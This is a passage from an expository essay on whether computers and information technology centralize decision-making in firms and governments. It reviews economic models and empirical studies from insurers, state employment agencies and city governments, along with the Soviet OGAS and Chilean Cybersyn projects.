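Better monitoring can make delegation safer. Jensen and Meckling gave the example of a product division that sells to outside customers. The division's profit reflects what customers think of its quality and service, so a chief executive who can measure that profit needs to know much less about how managers run the division. If better measurement lowers agency costs, more decisions can move down.

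Detailed monitoring can also let a boss dictate what staff do. The hourly instructions at Mrs. Fields depended on timely information from the shops. Armed Forces Journal's *Technology and leadership* quotes William Odom, a retired general and former director of the US National Security Agency. He thought that clogged information channels and a flood of email had made senior commanders more able and more inclined to "micromanage from afar". But he also worried that if everyone on a network made independent decisions, they would be less likely to work towards the same goal.

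Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the boss can see only results or also what workers are doing. Suppose a delivery company records only fuel use and late parcels. It can reward drivers for good results and let them choose their routes. If it also tracks every van minute by minute, a dispatcher can tell drivers where to turn, but this will improve deliveries only if the dispatcher knows enough about the roads. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that rules made without local knowledge forbid good choices as well as bad ones. They thought rules worked best against acts like theft, which are almost never in the firm's interest.

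Delegating a decision is still risky if headquarters measures performance accurately but leaves out something important. A manager whose bonus depends on low costs can save money by lowering quality, so headquarters also needs a cheap way to check quality. Without one, it may prefer to keep the decision or prescribe how people do the work.

Monitoring can reduce a subordinate's real authority even if nobody's formal rights change. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate's proposal went through 64% of the time. If monitoring raises the superior's chance of being informed from 20% to 60%, and the subordinate works as hard as before, the figure falls to 32%.

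### Decisions that depend on one another

Some decisions are difficult to leave to local people even if they are well informed and share the firm's aims. For example, two factories that share a railway siding cannot both load at the same time. Either headquarters has to coordinate their schedules or the factories have to agree on them.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue mainly that AI could shift ownership and control towards headquarters. They also explain why a centre can coordinate more easily. If n units all communicate through headquarters, they need n links, compared with n(n − 1) if each communicates directly with every other. For ten units, that is 10 links compared with 90, or with 45 if each pair counts only once. Headquarters can also enforce an agreement more easily, because it can cut a unit off from the whole network, while another unit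 can withhold only its own assets.

Cheaper communication reduces this advantage, as in Wyner and Malone's model. They give the example of the truck engine maker Caterpillar, which let independent repair shops use a national database of each engine's repair history instead of building a chain of shops.

It also takes time to assemble a complete picture. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, ask when current local information is better than older information about everything. In their simplest example, someone wants to estimate the current average of two independent quantities, which could be demand at two shops. Each varies around a known mean with variance σ². With today's figure from one shop only, the expected squared error is

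σ²/4

With figures from both shops that are τ days old, it is

(σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T))

where T is the time it takes for the correlation between an old figure and the current one to fall to about 37%. The single current figure is better once τ exceeds about 0.35T. If T is ten days, a report on both shops becomes less useful than today's figure from one shop after three and a half days.

The complete picture is worth a longer wait if decisions affect one another strongly. Moeller and Krishnamachari also model units that share a resource and incur a joint cost if they use too much of it in total. With ten units and T again at ten days, if the joint cost is a tenth as important as each unit's own costs, current local information is better once the complete picture is about five hours old. That age rises to three days if the two are equally important, and to eleven and a half days if the joint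 cost is ten times as important.

Faster networks make the complete picture more current and therefore more useful, but they don't determine who should use it. The comparison between that picture and the current local figure assumes that a decision-maker can have only one of them. A local manager who can see both will do at least as well as with either alone.

### How much can a centre take in?

Someone or something at headquarters has to make sense of the information it receives, even if that information arrives instantly and costs nothing to send. Jensen and Meckling argued that a chief executive who tried to make every detailed decision in a large firm would make major errors. They compared corporate strategic planning, as General Electric once practised it, to central planning of an economy. Headquarters set a plan for each division and judged the division by how closely it followed the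 plan, which required the planners to know an enormous amount. Many such planning staffs in American companies failed, which Jensen and Meckling saw as consistent with their theory.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a workshop paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) represent this limit by a number, K. Headquarters can process the local information of only K units, so it leaves the others alone even if it could in principle run each of them better. As K rises, more units come under central control.

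Sending more reports does not raise K, and may lower it if headquarters staff spend their time reading them. A chain with 100 shops and 5,000 products has 500,000 order quantities to set. No group of executives could check these every day, but a program can calculate all of them. So computers can move decisions up if they analyse data, but may leave decisions where they are if they only transmit it. Better analysis can also help shop managers, if it lets them make sense of national sales figures that would otherwise overwhelm them.

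### What would each mechanism look like in practice?

The mechanisms can operate together, but each should leave different evidence:

- Local knowledge becomes cheaper to send up, and decisions move up. Headquarters takes over decisions soon after it receives new data, mainly where the data capture most of what local people know.
- Wider information becomes cheaper to send down, and decisions move down. Local managers ask for approval less often and begin to respond to events elsewhere in the firm.
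- Workers can find answers more cheaply, and decisions move down. They solve a larger share of problems themselves.
- Questions become cheaper to ask, and decisions move up. Firms train workers less, and workers pass up a larger share of problems.
- Headquarters can measure results better, and decisions move down. It ties rewards to results and drops some of its approval rules.
- Headquarters can watch people's actions more closely, and decisions move up. It sends more instructions and overrules people more often, perhaps without changing their formal rights.
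- The centre can coordinate units more cheaply, and decisions move up. Central control grows most among units that depend heavily on one another.
- Units can communicate with one another more cheaply, and decisions move down. They make more arrangements directly, without going through headquarters.
- The centre can process more information, and decisions move up. Headquarters takes over decisions for which it already had the data, after it acquires better software or more analysts.

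## Did the first decades of computing centralize firms?

Between 1960 and 1991, researchers studied insurance companies, factories, newspapers, government agencies and small businesses to look for the effects that the forecasters had predicted. Their results conflict. Sweo (1995), in *Toward the Development of Information Technology Variables to Help Predict Organizational Structure*, reviewed 15 studies of computers and centralization, the latest from 1992. Seven concluded that computers increased centralization, six concluded that they reduced it, and two found no significant effect.

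Most early researchers recorded only whether an organization used computers. They seldom described the systems in enough detail to show which mechanism was at work, so explaining why their findings conflict requires comparing the studies.

### Life insurance companies

The first studies mostly supported Leavitt and Whisler. Sweo lists two 1960 publications by Ida Hoos, who studied office automation, among those that found more centralization. One of the two also found more specialized jobs.

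Whisler later studied life insurance companies, which were an obvious place to look because information was their main product and they had used punched-card machines since before 1900. In 1963 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed over 400 insurers employing nearly 90% of the industry's workers, and described insurance as a pioneer of office automation.

Whisler published his results in *The Impact of Computers on Organizations* (1970). As Crowston and Malone summarize them, the insurers cut clerical jobs but kept about as many supervisors and managers as before. Whisler also found little change in the number of levels. One company added levels in the upper part of its hierarchy and lost the same number in the lower part. So the insurers had mostly kept the middle managers whose decline he had predicted in 1958.

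Decisions moved up to higher managers, partly because the new systems tied departments together. Some insurers replaced departments that each sold one type of insurance with departments that each did one task for every policy. Before computers, clerks in two departments could often settle a shared problem between themselves, but now their solution had to fit an inflexible information system, so higher managers and the data-processing staff had to step in. Floyd Mann and Lawrence Williams, who studied office automation around 1960, noticed a similar effect. This upward shift fits the coordination mechanism better than Leavitt and Whisler's expectation that top managers would be better informed.

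Whisler thought the pattern was general. Zannetos and Sertel quote him saying that whenever he looked into a company with computers, he saw a change, and "it's always in the direction of centralization." They doubted his measure and his choice of industry.

In a 1967 paper, Whisler used salaries to measure centralization. He calculated the share of all managers' pay that went to the top 2, 4, 10 or 25% of managers, and treated a rising share as a sign that authority was moving up. But the share can also rise when authority moves down. Suppose a company has 100 managers. The president and nine division heads earn $20,000 each, and the other 90 earn $10,000 each, so the top 10% receive 18.2% of the pay. The president then lets the division heads set their own prices, and pays each of them $4,000 more for the added responsibility. The top 10% now receive 20.8%, so Whisler's measure would show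 centralization even though the president has delegated pricing decisions. Rajan and Wulf, who studied a later period, found higher pay for division heads alongside changes that they interpreted as delegation.

Insurers were also unusually easy to centralize. Zannetos and Sertel pointed out that insurers' policies were standard, that few of their decisions were urgent, and that insurers deliberately discouraged departures from central procedures. They had left some decisions to lower levels only because headquarters could not process all the details. Computers removed that obstacle, so insurers could centralize as they had already wanted to. A manufacturer whose products and customers keep changing may have better reasons to delegate, which a computer would not remove.

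Even in insurance, computers did not determine whether firms centralized. In *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work*, Appelbaum and Albin describe how some insurers later tried using computers to divide and prescribe work in the manner of Taylorism, while others tried using them to combine tasks and move decisions down the hierarchy.

### State employment agencies and a "cascade" of delegation

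Klatzky (1970), in *Automation, Size, and the Locus of Decision Making*, began with much the same theory as Leavitt and Whisler, expecting growth to force organizations to decentralize and automation to let them recentralize by giving top managers rapid feedback. The data came from US state employment agencies, which are public bodies rather than firms, and included decisions about hiring staff.

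The results were the reverse of both predictions. Agencies with more automation were much more decentralized, and larger agencies were slightly more centralized.

Klatzky explained the first result with what the paper calls a cascade effect:

1. The agencies used computers only for their most routine tasks, which reduced everyday problems at the lowest level.
2. First-line supervisors then had time for decisions that had previously been forced up to their bosses.
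3. The bosses, relieved of those decisions, could take on some of their own superiors' work, and so on up to the director.
4. The director could delegate more and spend the time on long-range planning and relations with other organizations.

On this account, a computer can move a decision to a lower level of an organization without processing information about it. No one in these agencies used a computer to help choose whom to hire, but managers had more time to make that choice.

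If authority passes down one level at a time, automation should affect lower-level decisions only through higher-level ones, and Klatzky found this pattern in the data. Klatzky also found that agency size and formal personnel procedures could not account for the link between automation and decentralization. But the evidence is still a correlation, and directors who already liked to delegate may have been quicker to automate.

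Klatzky questioned the 1958 forecast's premise that most decentralization was "negatively motivated", and suggested that executives in large organizations may want to delegate some decisions but be unable to until the work below them is more routine.

### Manufacturers, and the effect of firm size

According to Attewell and Rule's *Computing and Organizations* (1984), a 1976 study of manufacturing by Peter Blau and three colleagues found that computers were associated with more levels of line management and more decision-making by local managers. Both findings contradict Leavitt and Whisler.

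Computers came with more layers of managers, even though they replaced some of the work managers did. According to Crowston and Malone, Blau and colleagues suggested that this was because a computer provides an impersonal means of control and shortens the time it takes for results to reach the top. A tall hierarchy is slow when each level has to pass reports to the next. If the figures arrive directly, the firm can add a level with less delay.

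In 1977, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Huseyin Leblebici compared firms of similar size and also found more levels and more departments. Sweo counts their study among those that found less centralization. But Pfeffer and Leblebici added that computers might centralize a firm indirectly. Small firms are usually more centralized than large ones, so a firm that replaces workers with computers may become more centralized just because it has shrunk.

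These two effects can cancel out. In an invented example, researchers score centralization from 0 to 100. A computer lowers a firm's score by 6 points if the number of workers stays the same, but every 100 jobs cut raise it by 2 points. A firm that cuts 100 jobs ends up 4 points less centralized, one that cuts 300 ends up where it started, and one that cuts 500 ends up 4 points more centralized. Researchers who adjust for size will report a fall of 6 points in every case. Those who don't will report a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which firms they study. Both results could be right, because the first excludes the effect of job cuts and the second includes it.

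This could explain part of the conflict, but only if computers reduce the number of workers and smaller organizations are more centralized, and these conditions did not always hold. Crowston and Malone report that the economist Paul Osterman used census data for 1970 to 1978 and found that computers first reduced clerical employment, but that later growth in coordination work made up part of the loss. In Klatzky's study, the smaller agencies were slightly less centralized than the larger ones.

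### Organizations where little changed

Daniel Robey studied computer systems in eight organizations for *Computer information systems and organization structure* (1981) and found no change in the formal structure of five. Where the structure did change, the new system usually reinforced the existing structure. Robey concluded that computers were compatible with many kinds of organization and did not cause any particular kind. Researchers studying city governments reached a related conclusion, which they called reinforcement politics.

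If Robey was right, the earlier results are easier to reconcile. A researcher who visits insurers with strong central offices will see computers strengthen those offices, and one who visits companies with independent divisions may see the divisions gain power. But eight organizations are too few to establish Robey's claim, and only three of them changed at all. His result is also about formal structure, which can stay the same while real authority shifts.

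In another article, from 1983, Robey distinguished between uses of computers. Crowston and Malone report that systems that only automated existing procedures tended not to change the organization. That would help explain the cases where organizations did not change, since a payroll program gives nobody new information about prices or products.

### Interviews at 184 New York businesses

In 1984 Attewell and Rule reviewed the research and called the evidence "fragmentary and very mixed". They objected to people who, like most of the forecasters, deduced the effects of computers from general principles. They also thought that almost none of the studies could support a general conclusion, because most were case studies of organizations not chosen to be representative.

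Attewell and Rule thought the findings were contradictory only if computers must have a single effect on management. If several effects are possible, researchers should find out which conditions lead to each. They suggested comparing organizations by size, industry, workers' skills and how routine the work had been before computers, which required representative samples.

They then carried out such a study in greater New York. Rule, Gimlin and Sievers recall that the team at first knew better what to avoid from earlier research than what to do instead. The team eventually found a market research firm's list of private organizations known to have bought computers. According to Gimlin and Rule (1996), in *Computing and Social Change*, the team selected 200 establishments from different industries, sizes and parts of the region, and completed interviews at 160 of them between 1985 and 1987.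 They added 24 computerized businesses chosen at random from telephone directories, for a total of 184.

The interviews took place on site, with owners, managers or others who knew about the computers, and lasted from one hour to many hours spread over several visits. The largest establishment had 1,011 employees, but half had 57 or fewer. Fifty-five percent of the establishments were their firm's only location.

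Rule and Attewell found that most of the managers had shrewd, practical reasons for buying computers. Once the systems were in place, managers made decisions at a more abstract level and controlled the organization more closely and precisely.

This is probably the best evidence from the period that computers strengthened managers' control, because the sample was not limited to one industry or a few striking cases. But managers with closer control do not necessarily centralize decisions, since monitoring can also make it easier to delegate. Many of these businesses also had little decision-making left to centralize, since the owner of a firm with 20 employees at one address may already have made most of the important decisions.

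The answers came from people who ran the business or its computers, and clerks might have described the same changes differently. The team also left out businesses without computers, so it could not check whether managers there were tightening control too.

### Did the answer change around 1970?

One proposed explanation for the conflict is that the effect changed over time. According to Crowston, Malone and Lin in *Cognitive Science and Organizational Design*, Carter (1984), whose own research was on newspapers, noted that studies from before 1970 pointed to centralization and later studies to decentralization. The reason might be that firms had become more familiar with computers, or that the computers had improved.

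Sorting the 15 studies in Sweo's review by date gives some support to Carter.

| Date of publication | More centralization | Less centralization | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1969 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970–1984 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1985–1992 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

But the pattern depends on very few studies. Two of the five from the 1960s are by Hoos. One of the three in the last row is an article by George Huber that Sweo describes as conceptual, with untested hypotheses. Carter, who wrote in 1984, could have seen only the studies in the first two rows, and those in the second row split almost evenly.

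The dividing line is also awkwardly placed. Two of the three studies in the second row that found less centralization, Klatzky's and Hofer's, came out in 1970. So did Whisler's book, which is not among the 15. Klatzky's article appeared in April, so its data must be from the same period of computing as Whisler's, when firms used large central machines mainly for routine records. If Klatzky and Whisler reached opposite conclusions about similar machines, the machines can't explain the difference. The kind of organization studied and the way centralization was measured are more likely explanations.

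At least one later study also contradicts the pattern. *Impact of Information Technology on Organizations* (Wijnhoven and Wassenaar, 1990) examined 11 organizations in banking, services, government and industry. The systems generally contributed to more centralization and impersonal control. Professionals liked the systems because they spared them tedious work, while other workers experienced more routine, rigidity and dissatisfaction. The evidence is not strong, since management students collected the material in fairly unstructured investigations, but it shows that findings of centralization did not stop in 1970.

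Computers changed a great deal over these decades, and personal computers took over some of the work of mainframes. Rice (1991) notes in *Organic organizations and centralized units* that the early conclusions about centralization came from mainframes that processed transactions. But in 1987 Crowston and Malone still found few studies of personal computers or electronic mail, because most research was about older uses such as payroll. Personal computers therefore cannot explain why some researchers had already found decentralization in the 1970s. Better mainframe systems might explain it, but Sweo points out that nobody described the systems well enough to check.

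### Different measures of the same change

Reviewers do not always agree about what a study found. Attewell and Rule cite Blau and colleagues as evidence for more local decision-making, but Sweo counts the same study among the seven that found more centralization. If Sweo had classified it as Attewell and Rule do, the count would have been six against seven instead of seven against six.

Accounts of Carter's newspaper research also differ. Crowston and Malone report that computers led to new specialist jobs at newspapers, such as data-processing manager, whereas Sweo records no effect on specialization.

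Both accounts of Blau's study could be partly right, because authority can move down from headquarters and up from lower levels at the same time. Zannetos and Sertel distinguish a unit's relationship with its parent from relationships inside the unit. They discuss a company that was decentralizing as a matter of policy, but where Whisler's salary measure showed more centralization within a division. They suggest that the division head may have gained responsibility at the expense of the levels both above and below. If the local managers in Blau's study gained in the same way, a researcher could classify the result as either centralization or decentralization.

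Researchers also differed over which decisions to count. *Programmable Automation and the Locus of Decision-Making Power* followed the effects of computer-controlled production over time. It separated strategic decisions from operating decisions, and the authority to make decisions from influence over them. It found that the technology flattened the hierarchy but had no effect on strategic decisions. A researcher who averaged strategic and operating decisions into one score would miss such a difference.

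Rules also make centralization hard to measure, because a firm can let its plant managers make more decisions while writing more rules about how they make them. *Advanced Manufacturing Technology and Organization Structure* surveyed general managers at 185 metalworking firms and found that advanced manufacturing technology was associated with both decentralized decisions and more formal rules. Someone who measured only who signs off on decisions would report a gain in local authority, even though the rules might leave those managers little to decide.

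Comparing who makes the same decision before and after computers arrive can also mislead. Zannetos and Sertel expected computers to let lower managers take over some investment and product decisions, while top managers moved on to planning problems that nobody had previously been able to analyse. The comparison would then show decisions moving down, even though top managers still made the most important ones. Zannetos and Sertel preferred to ask how much judgement a unit's objectives leave to it, but admitted that they had not yet tried this in practice.

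The results are more consistent for the number of levels in a hierarchy. Of the ten studies of levels in Sweo's review, seven reported that computers increased them, two reported a decrease (one of these is Huber's untested article), and one reported that the effect depended on managers' control. This is fairly good evidence that early computers did not produce the flatter hierarchies many people expected. It is much weaker evidence about authority, because firms can add levels and still delegate more, as Blau's study suggests.

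### Which came first, the computer or the structure?

By the time George and King (1991), in *Examining the computing and centralization debate*, took up the question, researchers had defended at least four positions:

- Computers move decisions up.
- Computers move decisions down.
- Computers have no consistent effect of their own.
- The organization's existing structure and its managers' aims determine how it uses computers.

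The last position reverses the usual direction of cause and effect. Crowston and colleagues mention cases that Robey described in 1983, in which an organization installed a system after it had reorganized, so the system could not have caused the reorganization. Managers may have planned both together, for example by creating a central purchasing department and then buying software for it. A researcher who visited the firm only once would find both and might easily conclude that the software had centralized purchasing.

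Profitability can also create a misleading correlation between computers and management structure. Gimlin and Rule discuss the possibility that firms buy computers partly to look modern, and that profitable firms buy more because they can afford to. If those firms are also larger and have more levels of management, firms with more computers will tend to have more levels even if neither affects the other.

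If managers' aims determine how computers affect a firm, the effects should differ with how much control managers want. Sweo tested this by sending a questionnaire to 185 publicly held US banks, and 61 gave usable answers. The link between centralization and how fast a bank spread, stored and retrieved information depended on control. But Sweo also cites a 1992 study by Zeffane that measured both control and centralization and found no such interaction, so this explanation is still uncertain.

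To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure the same organizations before and after they computerize, and compare them with similar organizations that do not. Suppose that after firms install computers, the amount their plant managers can spend without approval falls from $20,000 to $10,000, a sign of centralization. If the limit fell by as much in similar firms without computers, perhaps because of a recession, researchers could not attribute the drop to the computers.

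Such comparisons are hard to make. Wijnhoven and Wassenaar note that when researchers ask about the past, the people who were there may have forgotten what happened, may misrepresent it or may have left. Following organizations over time is also difficult. When the New York team went back in 1993 and 1994, it could interview only 97 of the original 184 establishments, and 13 of those had merged or changed drastically for other reasons. The businesses that had closed were younger and smaller on average than those that remained.

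Studies of individual firms can also miss changes in the economy as a whole. Imagine two firms with 1,000 workers each, one centralized and the other not. Both buy computers, and neither changes who makes its decisions. But the computers help the centralized firm more, and ten years later it has 1,500 workers while the other has 500. A researcher who studied either firm would correctly report that computers had not centralized it. Yet the share of workers in the centralized firm would have risen from 50% to 75%.

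## Who gained power when governments computerized?

Robey's research suggested that computers usually reinforce the structure an organization already has. City governments offer a good test because American cities do much the same work under different kinds of leader. If computers favour whoever is already in charge, different officials should gain influence in different cities, but if they favour a particular kind of official, that official should gain influence in most cities.

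A group at the University of California, Irvine, ran this test in the 1970s. Its members included James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling, John King and Kenneth Kraemer, who directed the group's Urban Information Systems project. They studied influence inside city hall and mostly did not examine whether computers gave governments more power over citizens.

### What chief executives reported

In spring 1975 the group sent questionnaires to the chief executives and computing managers of 403 cities and 310 counties. About 80% of the cities and 70% of the counties replied. Dutton and Kraemer (1977) reported in *Technology and Urban Management* that 43% of the chief executives often received computer-generated reports from their departments. Local legislators used such reports less.

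Most of this information was simple. A typical example was a list of all city employees ranked by pay, from which managers learned that most of the highest paid were police officers. Executives who used more computer information were more likely to say that computers had improved their decisions and tightened their control over subordinates. Their answers did not depend on how early or how widely their government had computerized, or on how much it had spent doing so.

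Executives used more computer information where top managers made the decisions about expanding computing, and less where departments controlled the design of their own systems. It made no difference whether the city kept its machines in one place. All these links were weak, though, and the evidence about control came from executives, who had a reason to say that an expensive system worked if they had championed it. When Dutton and Kraemer adjusted for executives' general enthusiasm for computing, the links with better decisions and closer control shrank but did not disappear.

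### Who gained and lost in 42 cities

For more direct evidence, the group visited 42 cities in 1976. It chose cities of more than 50,000 people that used computers but differed in how they organized computing and how advanced it was. Six investigators did the fieldwork, spending about three person-weeks on each city. They interviewed officials, read records and wrote a history of the city's computing, then used it to judge whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official. Usually two investigators rated a city, and they settled disagreements by rechecking the history.

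Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, used these ratings to compare five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain | What the ratings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | City managers and other top administrators | Managers gained in 27% of cities |
| Technocratic | Planners trained in statistics and computer models | Planners gained in 27% |
| Old-style | Elected mayors and councils | Mayors gained in 19%; councils gained in 5% and lost in 20% |
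| Pluralistic | All of these groups together | One official's gains did not go with another's |
| Reinforcement | Whoever already controls the government | The winners differed with the form of government |

Computing had changed at least one official's influence in about 80% of the cities, but the changes were subtle. Officials made little use of the more ambitious systems, such as data banks on a city's population and economy. Each kind of official used them routinely in only about 10% of cities.

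Kraemer and Dutton found that different officials gained influence in different cities, and that the pattern followed the existing distribution of power. The mayor tended to gain in cities with a strong elected mayor, and the manager in cities where an elected council appoints a professional manager. In larger cities, where departments were already more independent, influence tended to move from the top manager to planners and departments. In cities where one kind of official used computers heavily, the others did too, which at first seemed to support the pluralistic hypothesis, but this shared use did not bring influence to all of them.

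In a third form of city government, voters elect commissioners who each typically run a department. *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (Kraemer and King, 2003) reports that computing strengthened the individual commissioners in these cities, but it gives no figures.

This is good evidence against the idea that computers favour the same kind of official everywhere, but weaker evidence for reinforcement. In a sample of 42, 27% is only about 11 cities. The investigators who judged who had gained power also knew who ran each city, so they may have been more likely to see gains by people who were already powerful. They also tried to judge a change over time from what they learned at one point in time.

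The results for city councils also fit the hypothesis poorly if "those in control" means the people with formal authority. In a council-manager city, the council has that authority because it hires and can dismiss the manager, but across the whole sample, councils lost influence four times as often as they gained it. The hypothesis fits better if "those in control" means the people with what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. A manager who decides which figures reach the council may already have more say over the budget than the members who vote on it.

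### How reinforcement works

The Irvine group called its explanation reinforcement politics. The process has four steps:

1. A city cannot afford every system its departments want, so somebody has to choose.
2. The people who control the government make the choice, or appoint the people who do. They favour systems that help them, such as one that tracks each department's spending.
3. The system gives them more information about the rest of the government, and gives it to them sooner.
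4. They use the information to check subordinates, defend their decisions and win arguments, including arguments about which system to buy next.

They can also leave a system unused if it threatens them.

*Centralization, Decentralization, and the Role of Information Technology in Managing the Metropolis* (Kraemer and King, 1986) describes how computers shifted power among departments in American cities. Local governments first bought computers in the 1950s to support accounting reforms that gave central finance departments more control over other departments' spending. Finance departments usually housed the machines, set the rules for using them and benefited most. Police departments gained when they got their own computers. As more departments began using computers, finance departments gradually lost control of computing.

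Chief executives benefited throughout, even when they did not run the computers. Lower officials sent them information in the hope of influencing their decisions, and computing staff put the executives' requests first. This may explain why the location of the computers made so little difference in the 1975 survey.

Computer specialists gained less power than many people had expected. They kept some independence because nobody else understood the machines, but they did not use the information in policy disputes. Planners did, and they were among the most frequent winners in the 1976 ratings. But Kraemer and King considered planners politically weak, partly because many of their models and data banks were too ambitious and failed.

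Computerization is less likely to reinforce existing power when outsiders decide what information a government must collect. *Computing and Public Organizations* (Kraemer and Dedrick, 1997) discusses a 1988 study by Judith Innes of environmental impact assessments and community development grants. Agencies seldom based decisions directly on the data they had to gather, but the data gave citizens and other newcomers a way to raise issues and question plans. Officials in these cases could not limit themselves to information that suited them.

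### Could computers reform a government?

Reformers have often hoped that computers would change how governments work, for example by making departments cooperate or bringing citizens into decisions. In their 2003 review, Kraemer and King tested four versions of this hope against the research, most of it American:

- Computers can reform public administration. They found that computers help only where people already expect the reform.
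- Computers can change organizational structures. They found little change, and mostly a strengthening of existing structures.
- Computers benefit managers, staff and citizens alike. They found that the main benefits went to the functions that the dominant political group favoured.
- Governments miss the benefits because managers do not understand the technology. They found that managers understand very well how it can serve their own interests.

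In the 1970s, federal projects tried to link the many public and private agencies that provided social services in large cities. The agencies were to share information about clients and resources, which might also have made it easier to merge them or control their budgets centrally. The projects failed despite large investments because the local agencies saw no benefit for themselves.

Kraemer and King concede that computers did help governments centralize budgeting and accounting, which gave elected officials and citizens more control over public money. Finance directors and department heads often had to reveal long-standing practices that fell short of professional standards. Kraemer and King even allow that without computers, central accounting might have failed as governments grew and decentralized.

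They treat this as a minor exception, because reformers had wanted central budgets since the early twentieth century. But if a reform fails without computers and succeeds with them, computers have changed who controls the money, even if reformers already wanted that control.

The new financial systems gave managers at each level more control over the level below. Supervisors could watch their subordinates' spending more closely, and top managers could act much faster, for example by cancelling the money for every vacant post at once. The systems also helped departments, because subordinates could see their own current balances and plan better.

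Most of this evidence is from the 1960s to the 1980s, before the internet and when personal computers were still new, so defenders of the reform hypothesis could object to relying on it. Kraemer and King reply that governments used personal computers mostly to write documents and connect to central machines, and that the few later studies agreed with the earlier ones. However, Kraemer and Dedrick point out that one small group did much of the research between 1976 and 1986. Its members shared methods and sometimes data, so agreement among their studies is less convincing than agreement among independent teams would be.

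### Middle managers in city governments

Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993) also applied the Irvine approach to the old question of whether computers eliminate middle managers. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, they reviewed 16 studies. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine pointed to more. They proposed that the result depends on who controls computing and who makes the organization's other decisions.

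Top managers who control computing can use it to replace middle managers, who cost money and may withhold information. Middle managers who control it can use it to enlarge their units, since their pay and status depend partly on how many people they manage. Who makes the organization's other decisions also matters, because it affects how much of middle managers' work a computer can do. If top managers make most of the decisions, middle managers mainly pass on information and apply rules, and a computer can do much of this. It can take over only a small part of their work if they make difficult decisions themselves.

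| Who controls computing | Other decisions centralized | Other decisions decentralized |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers | Fewer middle managers | Slightly fewer |
| Middle managers | Slightly more | More middle managers |

*Middle Management Downsizing* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1997) surveyed 155 city governments. Computing was associated with fewer middle managers where authority was centralized and more where it was decentralized. An average over all 155 cities could have hidden both patterns. But, as in the studies of firms, the management cuts may have come before the computers.

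In *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002) followed two Californian cities from 1985 to 1995 to see the order of events. In both cities, the head of computing reported directly to the city manager. The table gives the figures for the one they called New City, which invested heavily in computers.

| New City | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
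|---|---|---|---|
| Computer applications in use | 105 | 128 | 138 |
| Middle managers | 88 | 113 | 69 |
| Operations employees | 506 | 674 | 490 |

Between 1985 and 1990 the city added 23 applications and 25 middle managers. Over the next five years it added only 10 applications but cut 44 middle managers, or 39%. Top managers controlled computing in both periods, so neither their control nor the spread of computers can explain the timing of the cuts. The difference was the city's finances, as revenue grew by more than half in the first period but revenue per resident fell by over 30% in the second.

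Computers did affect how the city made the cuts. A new mapping system scheduled street repairs and sent out work orders, which middle managers in three departments had coordinated by hand. The city could then merge the three departments into two. A new budget system let department heads see their own accounts directly and let the city manager watch everyone's spending continuously. The manager said the system had allowed him to eliminate two posts and calculate the effects of further cuts.

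### Two attempts to manage a national economy

The Soviet and Chilean governments had much wider economic powers than a mayor has, and both considered using computers to manage large parts of national production. Neither built a lasting computerized system of central control.

The Soviet proposal was OGAS, a national network for collecting economic data and helping to plan production. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began promoting it in the early 1960s. He proposed a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. The government never built the full network, even though it already planned the economy from the top.

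*How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), by the historian Benjamin Peters, describes how rival parts of the Soviet government blocked a proposed national computer network. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration competed for control of the project. In October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, approved only a weaker version. Meanwhile, ministries built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. A full network would have given planners much information that ministries preferred to withhold.

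Reinforcement politics can explain this outcome if the ministries had more real authority over the economy than the planners did. That would also fit a 1977 study by Erik Hoffman, cited by Kraemer and Dutton, which concluded that Soviet leaders would use computers to pursue their traditional goals. But if researchers decide who was in control only after they know who won, no result can count against the theory. For a fair test, they would have to identify the powerful group beforehand, for example by finding out who approved spending on computers.

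Agre's (2002) version of the idea suits the Soviet case better. In his "amplification" model, people in an institution use technology, often in many different ways, for goals and relationships that the institution has already organized. Several rival groups can do this at once. Each Soviet ministry could use computers to strengthen its own position, and the centre could end up no better able to coordinate them.

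Chile's project, Cybersyn, began in 1971 under the socialist president Salvador Allende, whose government was taking over much of the country's industry. Its main designer was Stafford Beer, a British management consultant. Telex machines, which send typed messages over a wire, linked state-run factories to Santiago, where a computer was to check their figures for unusual changes. In Beer's design, a warning went first to the factory and reached higher officials only if people there failed to solve the problem in time. This resembles Garicano's model, where managers see only the problems that workers cannot solve.

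The network proved most useful for central coordination. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), by the historian Eden Medina, recounts that when truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex machines to find out about shortages and direct the transport it still had. The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973, and the project ended unfinished, too early to show whether factories would have kept the independence Beer wanted for them. But it does show that a network designed to protect local decisions can also serve central command in an emergency, though it can do little for a government that has lost control of its army.

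### From the front desk to the system designer

In the cases so far, officials used information from computers to make decisions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines what happens when the computer makes the decision, using the Dutch agencies that handle student grants and traffic fines as examples.

"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes three stages in the computerization of government agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and use their own judgement in each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but they enter the details into a computer that guides them and limits their choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer processes nearly all the cases, and the remaining staff design and manage the system or answer questions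 from the public.

The last stage still requires judgement, because somebody has to turn the law into a program. Suppose the law gives a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. The program's designer has to decide how to treat a student who rents a room but spends four nights a week at their parents' home. Front-line officials would have decided this one student at a time, and might have disagreed with each other, but the designer's decision applies to every such student.

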